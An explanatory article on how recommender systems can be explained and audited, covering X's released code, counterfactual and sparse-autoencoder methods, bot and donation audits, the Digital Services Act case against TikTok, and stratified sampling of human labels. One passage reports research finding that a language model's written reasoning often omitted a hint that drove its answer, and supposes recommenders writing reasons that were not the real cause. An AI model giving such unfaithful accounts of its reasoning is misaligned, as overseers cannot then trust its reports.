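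X's released code cannot confirm or refute claims about political bias. In January, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued that a preference for right-wing extremist content is now in the model rather than the code, because the model has learned that outrage attracts replies (Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*). The mechanism is plausible, but testing it requires measuring what users see.

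Even readable code can be misread. Wiedemann also said that earlier versions had directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The 2023 code did contain labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican", but the technology executive Anil Dash told Fortune (2023) that the explanation for them was probably boring. The labels show that Twitter kept track of whose post it was, but showing favouritism would require finding where a label changed a score.

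Without an independent check, readers also have to take X's word that the published code is the code it runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to verify this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Testing the model from outside

Researchers have developed ways to explain a model's choices without reading its internal numbers. A post-hoc explanation is a reason that somebody works out after the model has made its choice. One common method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin popularised in 2016 under the name LIME, works roughly like this when applied to a recommender:

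1. Pick one recommendation to explain.
2. Make many copies of the user's history and remove some items at random from each.
3. Run the recommender on every copy and record the score of the recommended item.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts the score from which items are present.

One way to explain a recommender's scores is to fit a weighted sum to them and read off the weights, but these can be wrong. Suppose a recommender gives a crime drama a score of 1 if the user has watched either of two detective series, and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting weighted sum gives each series a weight of 0.5. For a user who has watched both, this implies that removing one series from their history would lower the score by 0.5, when the score would actually stay at 1.

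A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change to the history that would change the list. Here the explanation would be "if you had watched neither series, this drama would not be on your list". Anyone with access to the model can check whether this is true by deleting both series from the history and running the model again.

The search can be slow. X's small model accepts a history of 127 actions, which gives 127 single deletions to test, 8,001 pairs and 333,375 triples. Ghazimatin and colleagues found a fast exact method in 2020, but only for recommenders that rank items by simulating random walks through a network of users and items. In 2021, Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy extended the approach to neural recommenders by estimating how the scores would have changed if certain actions had been missing from the training data.

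Removing an item from a user's history can mean two things. Engineers can delete the item from the history the model reads, or they can retrain the model as if the user had never interacted with it. Deleting the item is quick, but traces of the interaction remain in the trained model. This is suitable for showing a user what clearing part of their history would do today, but it isn't enough for a company that has promised to forget the data.

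X's May release lets outsiders run a quick test of how one item in a user's history affects Phoenix's predictions. The demonstration includes a history of three posts, about American football, basketball and ice hockey, and anyone can delete the basketball post and run the program again. Phoenix predicts the reaction to each post independently of the other candidates, so any change in a post's probabilities must come from the edited history. The result applies only to a small, frozen model with a sports collection, and it shows which item changed the predictions but not what the model had learned from it.

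### Sparse autoencoders

Some researchers try to find out what the model has learned by translating its internal numbers into something people can name. At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a list of numbers *x*, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list using a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once:

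$$f = \max(0,\, W_1x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training chooses the *W*s and *b*s to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term makes the rebuilt list $\hat{x}$ close to the original. The second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Researchers then look at the items or histories that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "1980s horror". To test the name, they can turn the feature up and see whether more horror films appear.

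*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to transformers that predict a user's next item. The features were easier to interpret than the model's original numbers, and the researchers could use them to steer its recommendations. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported using a method called RecSAE to find hundreds of recognisable concepts in recommenders trained only on item IDs. This is encouraging for inspecting models like Phoenix, which also work from IDs.

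The steering tests are the better evidence, because a name based on a feature's strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the original list exactly, and whatever it misses goes unexplained. There is also no single correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting values, and in one large comparison only about 30% of the features matched.

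Naming features also takes human judgment, the scarce resource this approach was meant to save. With 2,048 features and ten examples of each, a rater working at the MovieLens pace of 20 seconds per item would need about 115 hours. That is feasible for a model that doesn't change. If the model learns continuously, someone would have to keep checking whether the names still fit.

### Faithful and persuasive explanations

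A faithful explanation correctly describes what led the model to its choice, while a persuasive one makes people accept that choice. Platforms can easily measure persuasion because persuaded users click more.

In a 2005 study, *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*, Bilgic and Mooney tested whether explanations of book recommendations helped people judge the books or only persuaded them. Participants read an explanation with the book's title and author hidden, and guessed how they would rate the book. They then looked at information about the book and rated it again. If the explanation had helped them judge the book, the two ratings should have been close.

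One explanation showed how users with similar taste had rated the book. An earlier study had found this style especially good at persuading people to accept a recommendation, but Bilgic and Mooney found that it led participants to overestimate the books. Participants made better estimates with two other styles, one listing matching keywords and the other listing their own past ratings that had influenced the recommendation. They gave their second rating before reading the book, so the study measured how well each explanation matched a better-informed first impression. It did not test whether the explanations led people to books they enjoyed.

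An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead people. A recommender that relies on similar users' ratings can truthfully display them, and people may still overestimate how much they will like the item. Conversely, a plot summary can help somebody choose a film even if the recommender has never processed it. Evaluators therefore need separate tests for faithfulness and usefulness, and a rise in clicks does not establish either. They can test faithfulness by removing the stated reason and checking whether the recommendation changes, and usefulness by comparing people's expectations with their later ratings.

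### Recommenders that write their own reasons

Recommenders built on language models can write a rationale for each choice. OneRec-Think, which Kuaishou described in 2025, writes one before it recommends a video, and in a live test users spent 0.159% more time in the app. That suggests the extra step improved the recommendations, at least by the platform's measure, but it doesn't show that the text gives the real reasons for them.

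A recommender's written explanation may not give the real reason for its choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a language model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases. A recommender could similarly choose a video because it is popular but write that it chose the video because the user loves travel.

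A rater who reads a recommender's rationale and finds it sensible has measured how persuasive it is, not whether it caused the choice. If the rationale for a video is that the user watched travel videos, an evaluator can test it by deleting those videos from the history. If the same video comes back with a new reason, the first reason was probably not the cause. When the model writes its reasoning before choosing, the evaluator can also edit that text and see whether the choice changes to match. A rationale written after the choice cannot have influenced it, so the deletion test is even more important there.

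### What a readable model costs

Platforms could avoid some of these problems by using simpler models. In *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, Steck (2019) used one weight for each pair of items. In a film recommender, a film's score would be the sum of the weights that connect it to the films in the user's history, so each weight shows how much one past film contributed.

On a large set of MovieLens ratings, the model's recall at 20 was 0.391, against 0.395 for a well-known neural recommender. On a collection of songs, its recall was much higher than the neural model's, at 0.333 against 0.266. In the same year, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and well-tuned simple methods often beat six of those.

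These results show that an opaque model isn't always more accurate, but they come from tests on logged data, which can rank recommenders badly. The catalogues were also small and stable. A model with a weight for every pair of the 31,272 films in Smucker and Chamani's collection would have 978 million weights, too many for people to read, though they could read any single one. A model for a billion posts would need a billion billion weights, and a post published a minute ago would have no useful ones.

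Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much a platform the size of X would lose by using a readable model. The live tests that companies report usually compare a new opaque model with an older opaque one. A compromise that gives up less is to keep the last step readable, as X does with its weighted sum. Engineers who see that predicted replies lifted an infuriating post to the top of the feed can lower the weight on replies, even if they don't know why the model predicted them.

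## How can outsiders audit a recommender they cannot see into?

Most platforms publish far less about their recommenders than X does, so researchers, journalists and regulators usually have to work from what a recommender shows people. An audit is a structured check of a system's behaviour against a stated standard, such as "men and women should see the same job adverts". The conclusions auditors can draw depend on who receives the recommendations and what the auditors compare them with.

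### Scripted accounts

Auditors can get recommendations without recruiting anyone by having a program use the accounts:

1. They open new accounts and write a rule for each, such as "watch every video about dieting to the end and skip the rest".
2. A program follows the rule and records what the platform recommends.
3. Raters or a classifier label the recorded items.
4. The auditors compare the labels between rules, or follow how they change over time.

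An audit with test accounts can prove that a recommender will show certain items to an account that behaves in a certain way. It can't show how many real people behave like that, or whether the recommender led them to worse items than they would have chosen without it. Suppose 30% of the videos watched by an account that clicks only on recommendations are extreme. If a person with the same history who ignored the recommendations would have watched 40%, the recommender reduced the share of extreme videos.

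Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, raise this objection to earlier audits of YouTube. Studies of real people's viewing have the opposite gap, because they record what people watched but not what YouTube offered them. The researchers' method combines the two approaches. They took 15 months of desktop browsing by a panel of 87,988 Americans, cut the YouTube histories into stretches of 120 videos, and selected stretches from 125 people, 32 of them centrist viewers and 93 viewers of far-right channels. Histories that were mostly far-right made up about 1% of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.

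For each history, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar's top 30, and the third took a random video from the homepage's top 15. With repeats, this made 1,304 runs. The researchers scored each video's political leaning from left to right according to its channel and compared the bots.

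For centrist viewers, the four bots watched similar material. For far-right viewers, the three bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was larger for more partisan viewers. The gap also grew with the number of far-right videos among the last six that the bots had watched together, which counts against the idea that YouTube overreacts to a short burst of such videos. The results for far-left viewers were much the same.

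In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist's watch history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of the new videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, as it worked in early 2023, did not on average push heavy viewers of partisan videos towards more partisan ones. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. The study compares people's choices with what they would watch if they followed the recommender blindly, not with what they would watch on a YouTube without recommendations. If someone always picks the angriest of 30 suggested videos, the method attributes the result to that person's preference, even though the recommender suggested all 30. Earlier recommendations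 may also have shaped the person's taste. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains why it is hard to infer from people's behaviour under one recommender what they would have come to like under another.

The regression behind the claim about averages also needs careful interpretation. It gives a gap of 0.029 for the bot that took the top sidebar video, on a scale where videos have a standard deviation of 0.08. That figure is the regression's intercept, so it is the predicted gap for a history with no centre, right or far-right videos, not the average gap across users. The direct comparison of the bots is easier to trust. Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits, including that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days and that the panel excluded phones.

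### Paired accounts

To test whether a recommender treats people differently because of a trait such as gender, auditors can create accounts that differ only in that trait. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) used 1,000 simulated browsers, half set to "male" and half to "female" in Google's advertising settings. All of them visited the same job sites, and the study then collected the adverts Google showed them on a news site. Adverts for a coaching service for jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group.

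The researchers assigned the setting at random, so the setting caused the difference, but they could not tell who was responsible. The advertiser may have asked for men, Google's model may have learned that men clicked more, or other advertisers may have outbid the coaching service for women.

A finding of no difference would have proved less, because a platform can ignore the declared gender and infer it from behaviour, in which case it would infer the same gender for two accounts that behave identically. Auditors can vary the behaviour too, but then they have to decide what "behaving like a woman" means. They also need many pairs of accounts, since even two accounts with identical histories get somewhat different recommendations.

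### Data donated by real users

European privacy law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and some are willing to share it with researchers. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou et al., 2024) uses the donated histories of 347 TikTok users, which contain 9.2 million videos, or about 26,500 per person. A rater working at the MovieLens pace of 20 seconds per item would need 25 working years to rate all 9.2 million.

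Donated histories are the best outside evidence of what real people receive on their phones, in order, over months or years, but they can't show what those people would have received if they had behaved differently. One study found that people spent more time per day on TikTok the longer they had used it, which could mean that the recommender got better at keeping them watching or that they grew fond of the app. Donors are also volunteers, so people who are ashamed of what they watch are probably underrepresented.

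### Experiments in the browser

Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to record Twitter's feed. An extension can also change what happens on the page, which lets outsiders run a randomised experiment without the platform's permission.

*Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla, 2022) audited YouTube's recommender with a browser extension that gave 22,722 volunteers a button for rejecting a recommendation. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing in the control group. People judged the similarity of tens of thousands of pairs of videos, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgments to count how often later recommendations resembled a rejected video. Compared with sending nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike 12% and "Not interested"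 11%.

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics, since that could create echo chambers. This is a fair criticism of the measure, because someone who rejects one video about knitting may be happy to see another. But it doesn't explain why the button with the clearest label had the least effect.

Experiments using browser extensions can measure effects on people as well as on feeds. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. But an extension can only rearrange or hide what the platform has already delivered, so it can't test a different method of retrieval. Most extensions also don't work inside phone apps.

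### Experiments with the platform's own data

A platform can change the real feed, on phones, for as many users as it likes. In 2020 Meta let academics design such a test with 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users (Guess et al., 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). For three months, Meta gave a random group of them chronological feeds. This group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

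No outside design could have matched this for size or realism. However, Meta's staff handled the raw data, and Meta controlled the recommender that the chronological feed was compared with. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company had temporarily changed its ranking during the experiment to show less untrustworthy news. The comparison may therefore make the ordinary algorithm look better than it was. A test on individuals also can't show what would happen if everybody's feed changed and publishers adapted.

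### When are two feeds too different?

Even identical accounts get different feeds, so an auditor comparing two accounts needs a rule for how much difference to tolerate. Cen and Shah (2020) derived such a rule in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* for any regulation of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two inputs". One of their examples is a regulation that the articles a user sees giving medical advice on COVID-19 should not depend on the user's politics.

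They treat a feed as *m* items drawn independently from a probability distribution with *r* unknown parameters. The auditor submits the two inputs, estimates the parameters from each feed ($\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\theta'$), and reports a violation if

$$(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta')^{\top} I(\tilde\theta)\,(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta') \;\ge\; \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here ε is the highest acceptable chance of accusing a platform that complies, and $\chi^2_r(1-\varepsilon)$ is a standard cutoff from the chi-squared distribution. $I$ is the Fisher information, which is large when the parameters can be estimated precisely from a feed.

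Suppose the only parameter is θ, the share of medical articles that come from right-leaning outlets. Its Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). With 100 articles per feed and ε at 5%, the cutoff on the right-hand side is 2 × 3.84/100, or 0.077. If right-leaning outlets supply 20% of a left-leaning user's medical articles and 30% of a right-leaning user's, the left-hand side is 0.1²/0.16 = 0.0625, and the platform passes. With 1,000 articles per feed, the cutoff falls to 0.0077 and the same ten-point difference is a violation, so a pass on short feeds is weak evidence of compliance.

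The order of the inputs can also change the result. For example, shares of 20% and 32% fail the test when the first feed is the baseline (0.09) but pass when the second is (0.066). Cen and Shah suggest running the test both ways or using the midpoint.

The method lets an auditor draw conclusions about users' decisions without meeting any users. A user's politics can affect the feed, and the feed can affect decisions, so if a good test can't tell two feeds apart, a test of the decisions that follow from them can't do better. Cen and Shah compare their estimator to the "most gullible user", who believes whatever is in the feed. The guarantee holds only as feeds become very long, and it applies to one pair of feeds at a time. If an auditor tests 100 independent pairs at ε = 5% and treats any failure as a violation, a platform that complies perfectly will fail 99.4% of the time. The auditor can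 instead allow some share of pairs to fail.

Platforms can also make the test easier to pass by showing more varied material, which lowers the Fisher information. In the example, shares of 5% and 15% fail at 100 articles, while 50% and 60% pass. Cen and Shah welcome this because it gives platforms a reason to mix viewpoints, and they show that under some conditions a platform can comply without compromising its own goals. The test also makes the legality of a ten-point gap depend on how varied the feed is.

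Two limits matter more for recommenders. The test only compares feeds, so a platform that sent everyone the same bad medical advice would pass. It also treats items as independent draws, so shuffling a feed doesn't change the result. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends the approach to differences that build up over time and still requires only the ability to query the algorithm. However, someone must still specify which two feeds should be similar.

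### When every item passes

Some harms come from the series of items a person sees rather than from any single item. Suppose two platforms each have 1,000 users who watch 100 videos apiece, and on both platforms 5% of all impressions are dieting videos that break no rule. On platform P, everyone sees five of these videos, while on platform Q, 50 people see nothing else and the other 950 see none.

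A rater who checks impressions one at a time will mark every video acceptable on both platforms. Even a rater told to count dieting videos will find 5% on each. Relevance labels could make Q look better, because its dieting videos go only to people who watch them.

Raters can detect the difference by looking at two random videos from each person's history. Both will be about dieting in 0.2% of cases on P and 5% of cases on Q, so 1,000 pairs from each would include about two such cases on P and 50 on Q. Finding the repetition therefore takes fairly little work if the platform or a donor supplies whole histories. Deciding how much repetition is harmful is harder, because the same hundred dieting videos may be harmless to someone training for a marathon and dangerous to someone recovering from an eating disorder.

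### What the Digital Services Act requires

European Union law now obliges the largest platforms to look for harms of this kind. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as Rijo (2026) sets out in *Explaining systemic risk*. Four of its articles bear on auditing:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the risks that the service creates, including those from its recommender, every year and before launching any feature likely to affect them critically |
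| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 40 | Give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and give researchers access to data |

The risks include harm to minors and serious consequences for mental well-being. Platforms must publish their assessments and audit reports, so outsiders can read how a company judges its own risks.

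Platforms' own risk assessments can be vague. In its 2025 assessment, TikTok recognises that repeatedly viewing similar videos may harm people even if each video follows its rules. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok does not rate this risk separately. It rates a whole category, which also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use, as "Medium-High" before its countermeasures and "Medium" after them.

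The main countermeasure is "dispersion", which spaces out similar videos, but the assessment doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. A rule against three dieting videos in a row, for instance, would still allow two out of every three videos to be about dieting. TikTok supports the lower rating with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok does not remove, so those figures can't show whether dispersion works.

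Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, auditors can demand data and access to premises, which is more access than any academic has. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform chooses and pays its auditors, so they have less reason than academics to look for problems, although the Act restricts what other business they may do with the platform.

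Researchers have two routes to data under Article 40. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as view counts. For anything else, they apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland, and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. This route opened in October 2025. If the regulator approves, the platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

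Even the simpler route, access to public data, has met resistance. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over such access, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

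### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Act because of its "rabbit hole effect". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the proceedings had opened on 19 February 2024 and had already produced two other preliminary findings in 2026, one in February about addictive design and another in July about how TikTok protects minors.

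The European Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm leads people into rabbit holes. TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, but in the Commission's view it never analysed them properly. The Commission also alleges that TikTok's countermeasures don't work. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports its view that dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission blames the weight the algorithm gives to viewing time, and wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, and test the algorithm regularly.

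Officials told reporters that they had analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos, so a reviewer who checked each one separately would have found no violations.

TikTok rejects the finding. It called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). It also said it gives users direct control over what they see. The company can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

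Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Outsiders also don't know how it picked the 20,000 videos or how many users get feeds like these. Its claim about "not interested" is at least plausible, since Mozilla found the same weakness in YouTube's button. The counterfactual bots suggest that users can alter YouTube's sidebar within a few dozen videos by changing what they watch, but that would be little help to someone who can't stop watching.

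TikTok itself may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which revealed that the company had a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Withholding a safety feature is hard to defend, but comparing that group with other users could show how much repetition the changes prevent.

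### How much access is enough?

One official told reporters that the TikTok tests had not needed the exact algorithm. That seems to contradict Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. By black-box access they mean the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, which is all that most outside auditors have. They give several reasons why it falls short:

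- An AI system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures.
- Auditors can't examine the parts of a system separately. With a recommender, they can't tell whether a missing post failed to reach the ranker or a later filter removed it.
- A developer that knows the test can fix the tested cases and leave the underlying flaw.
- Finding a failure gives little guidance on how to correct it.

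Casper and colleagues also note that a limited number of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't rule out failures without further assumptions. Cen and Shah's guarantee, for example, relies on assumptions about how the platform generates feeds.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends giving auditors two kinds of access beyond querying the system. "White-box" access covers the model's internal numbers and the ability to retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Much of the paper's argument for white-box access concerns attacks on language and image models, and an auditor might gain little from a recommender's internal numbers because they are so hard to interpret. The argument for outside-the-box access applies well to recommenders. With a record of past A/B tests, an auditor could learn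 in an afternoon what would take months to find out with bots, such as what happens to vulnerable users if the ranking ignores viewing time.

The Commission's investigators had this second kind of access, since they obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. Their remark about the algorithm is therefore not evidence that queries are enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. It argues that queries provide direct evidence about the system in use, whatever is inside it, and carry less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues would probably agree, since they want other access in addition to queries. An auditor who saw only documents would know how TikTok meant dispersion to work but might never learn that it didn't work as intended.

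### What the platforms reply

Companies have tended to argue for the most limited form of access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right for recommenders, because the code explains little without the trained model and the data, but that is a reason to give auditors the model and data as well as the code.

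Trade secrets and security are stronger objections. A leaked ranking model would help competitors, as well as spammers looking for ways around it. Casper and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. A platform could likewise let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, or it could run their tests on its own servers and return only the results. The second option could still expose the model, since some results would let an auditor reconstruct it, and nobody has yet designed a system that is both flexible and safe.

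Privacy is the strongest objection to these audits, but platforms can also misuse it. A viewing history can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation, and a donor's data may include messages or posts from friends who never agreed to share them. In 2021 Facebook cited privacy and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission when it shut the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were donating the political adverts they saw. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not require this. Scripted accounts and Cen and Shah's test avoid the privacy problem because they need no real person's data. But studying harms that depend on who is watching, such as those from a run of dieting videos, may require real histories, which is why Article 40 has a regulator rather than the platform decide who may see them.

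## How should a fixed number of human judgments be sampled?

The European Commission has not revealed how it picked the 20,000 TikTok videos its experts analysed, so outsiders can't use the share of troubling videos among them to estimate the rate for TikTok as a whole. Anyone measuring such a rate has a review budget, the number of human judgments available in a given period. Before using it, they have to choose the rate's denominator.

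### Impressions, items or users

Suppose a video platform sorts its catalogue into three groups by popularity, with these (invented) rates of bad recommendations:

| Group | Share of impressions | Share of catalogue | Bad recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Middling | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| Rare | 5% | 90% | 20% |

Weighting each group by its impressions gives an error rate of

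$$0.80 \times 1\% + 0.15 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.55\%$$

Weighting by the number of items gives

$$0.01 \times 1\% + 0.09 \times 5\% + 0.90 \times 20\% \approx 18.5\%$$

Both figures are correct. The impression-weighted rate is the chance that a recommendation shown to a user is bad. The item-weighted rate describes how well the recommender places a typical item, which matters more to a little-known creator whose videos keep reaching the wrong people. If the rate of bad recommendations for popular videos doubled to 2%, the impression-weighted rate would rise to 3.35%, but the item-weighted rate would hardly change.

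Impression weighting also gives heavy users more weight. Suppose half of the users see 10 recommendations a day, of which 10% are bad, and the other half see 190, of which 1% are bad. The rate across all impressions is 1.45%, but the average rate per user is 5.5%. A platform that cares about newcomers, who have given it little data and often see few recommendations, should probably look at the per-user average too.

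### Dividing 1,000 labels between groups

The simplest way to estimate the 2.55% is to label *n* impressions drawn at random. The standard error, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0255 \times 0.9745}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.50 \text{ percentage points}$$

About 95% of such samples would give an estimate between 1.6% and 3.5%.

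Stratified sampling does better by drawing a separate random sample from each group, or stratum. The platform knows each group's share of impressions, $W_h$, from its logs, so it can multiply each group's measured rate by that share and add up the results. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of labels in the group and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of its labels. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes this error as small as possible:

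$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_k W_k S_k}$$

| Group | $W_h$ | $S_h$ | $W_h S_h$ | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.80 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 602 |
| Middling | 0.15 | 0.218 | 0.033 | 247 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 151 |

The standard error falls to about 0.42 points. A simple random sample would need about 1,420 labels to match it. Most of the gain comes from moving labels towards the less predictable groups, since a split of 800, 150 and 50 would lower the error only to 0.48 points.

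The best split for one population can be very poor for another. To estimate the rate by item, Neyman allocation would put about 946 labels on rare videos and three on popular ones. The standard error would be 1.2 points, compared with 2.9 for the split in the table. But the same allocation would give the rate by impression a standard error of 4.6 points, which is larger than the rate itself.

The formula also requires the rates that the platform is trying to measure. One solution is to label a small pilot sample in each group first. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested this in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, using about 1.7 million comments from news sites and a simple keyword filter they had built to remove toxic ones. They wanted to estimate the share of the remaining comments that were toxic, which was 4.1%. They grouped the comments by scores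 from a language model. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved no labels. With too many groups, the pilot samples used up labels that would have been more useful elsewhere.

A poor classifier makes these estimates less precise but does not bias them, because people supply the labels and the size of each group is known. Wei and colleagues chose this task because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. The keyword filter in the study was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments.

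YouTube uses stratified sampling to estimate its daily violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. A classifier sorts views into four levels of risk, with a fifth group for videos that have no score yet, and trained reviewers label a sample from each. Each day, YouTube recalculates how it divides the sample among these groups, using the rates from the previous 90 days. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, works through a hypothetical day with 4,000 labelled views and a true rate of 0.2%. The riskiest 1% of views received 6.4% of the labels, and the standard error was 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views for the same precision.

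Barnett also tried nine groups instead of five, which lowered the error only from 0.054 to 0.052. Even with a good design, one day's estimate is rough, since an error of 0.054 is more than 25% of the rate. Averaging the estimates over a 91-day quarter reduces the error to about 0.006. Barnett assessed the sampling method without access to YouTube's data or code, and did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

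### Giving each impression its own chance

Importance sampling goes further and gives every impression its own chance of selection. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for the unequal chances:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *N* is the total number of impressions, $y_i$ is 1 if impression *i* is bad and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of being in the sample. A sampled impression that had a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 impressions. The estimate is right on average however the platform sets the chances, as long as it knows them and every bad impression has a chance above zero.

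Being right on average is not enough, though. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of a million impressions as suspicious, and the platform labels 500 of those and 500 of the other 990,000. Each suspicious impression in the sample stands for 20 and each of the others for 1,980. If raters find 100 bad impressions among the suspicious ones and one among the rest, the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 20 + 1 \times 1{,}980}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.40\%$$

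Without that single bad impression, the estimate would have been 0.20%. If the true rate is 0.40%, this design has a standard error of about 0.20 points. A simple random sample of 1,000 has the same standard error, though it would include about four bad impressions instead of 101. Finding 97 more doesn't improve precision because the classifier missed about half of the bad impressions. Neyman allocation would reduce the standard error to 0.15 points by labeling about 83 suspicious impressions and 917 others.

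A common warning sign for very unequal weights is Kish's effective sample size:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of label *i*. It equals the number of labels when all weights are the same, and is about 510 for the 1,000 labels in this example. It can mislead in either direction because it ignores what the labels say.

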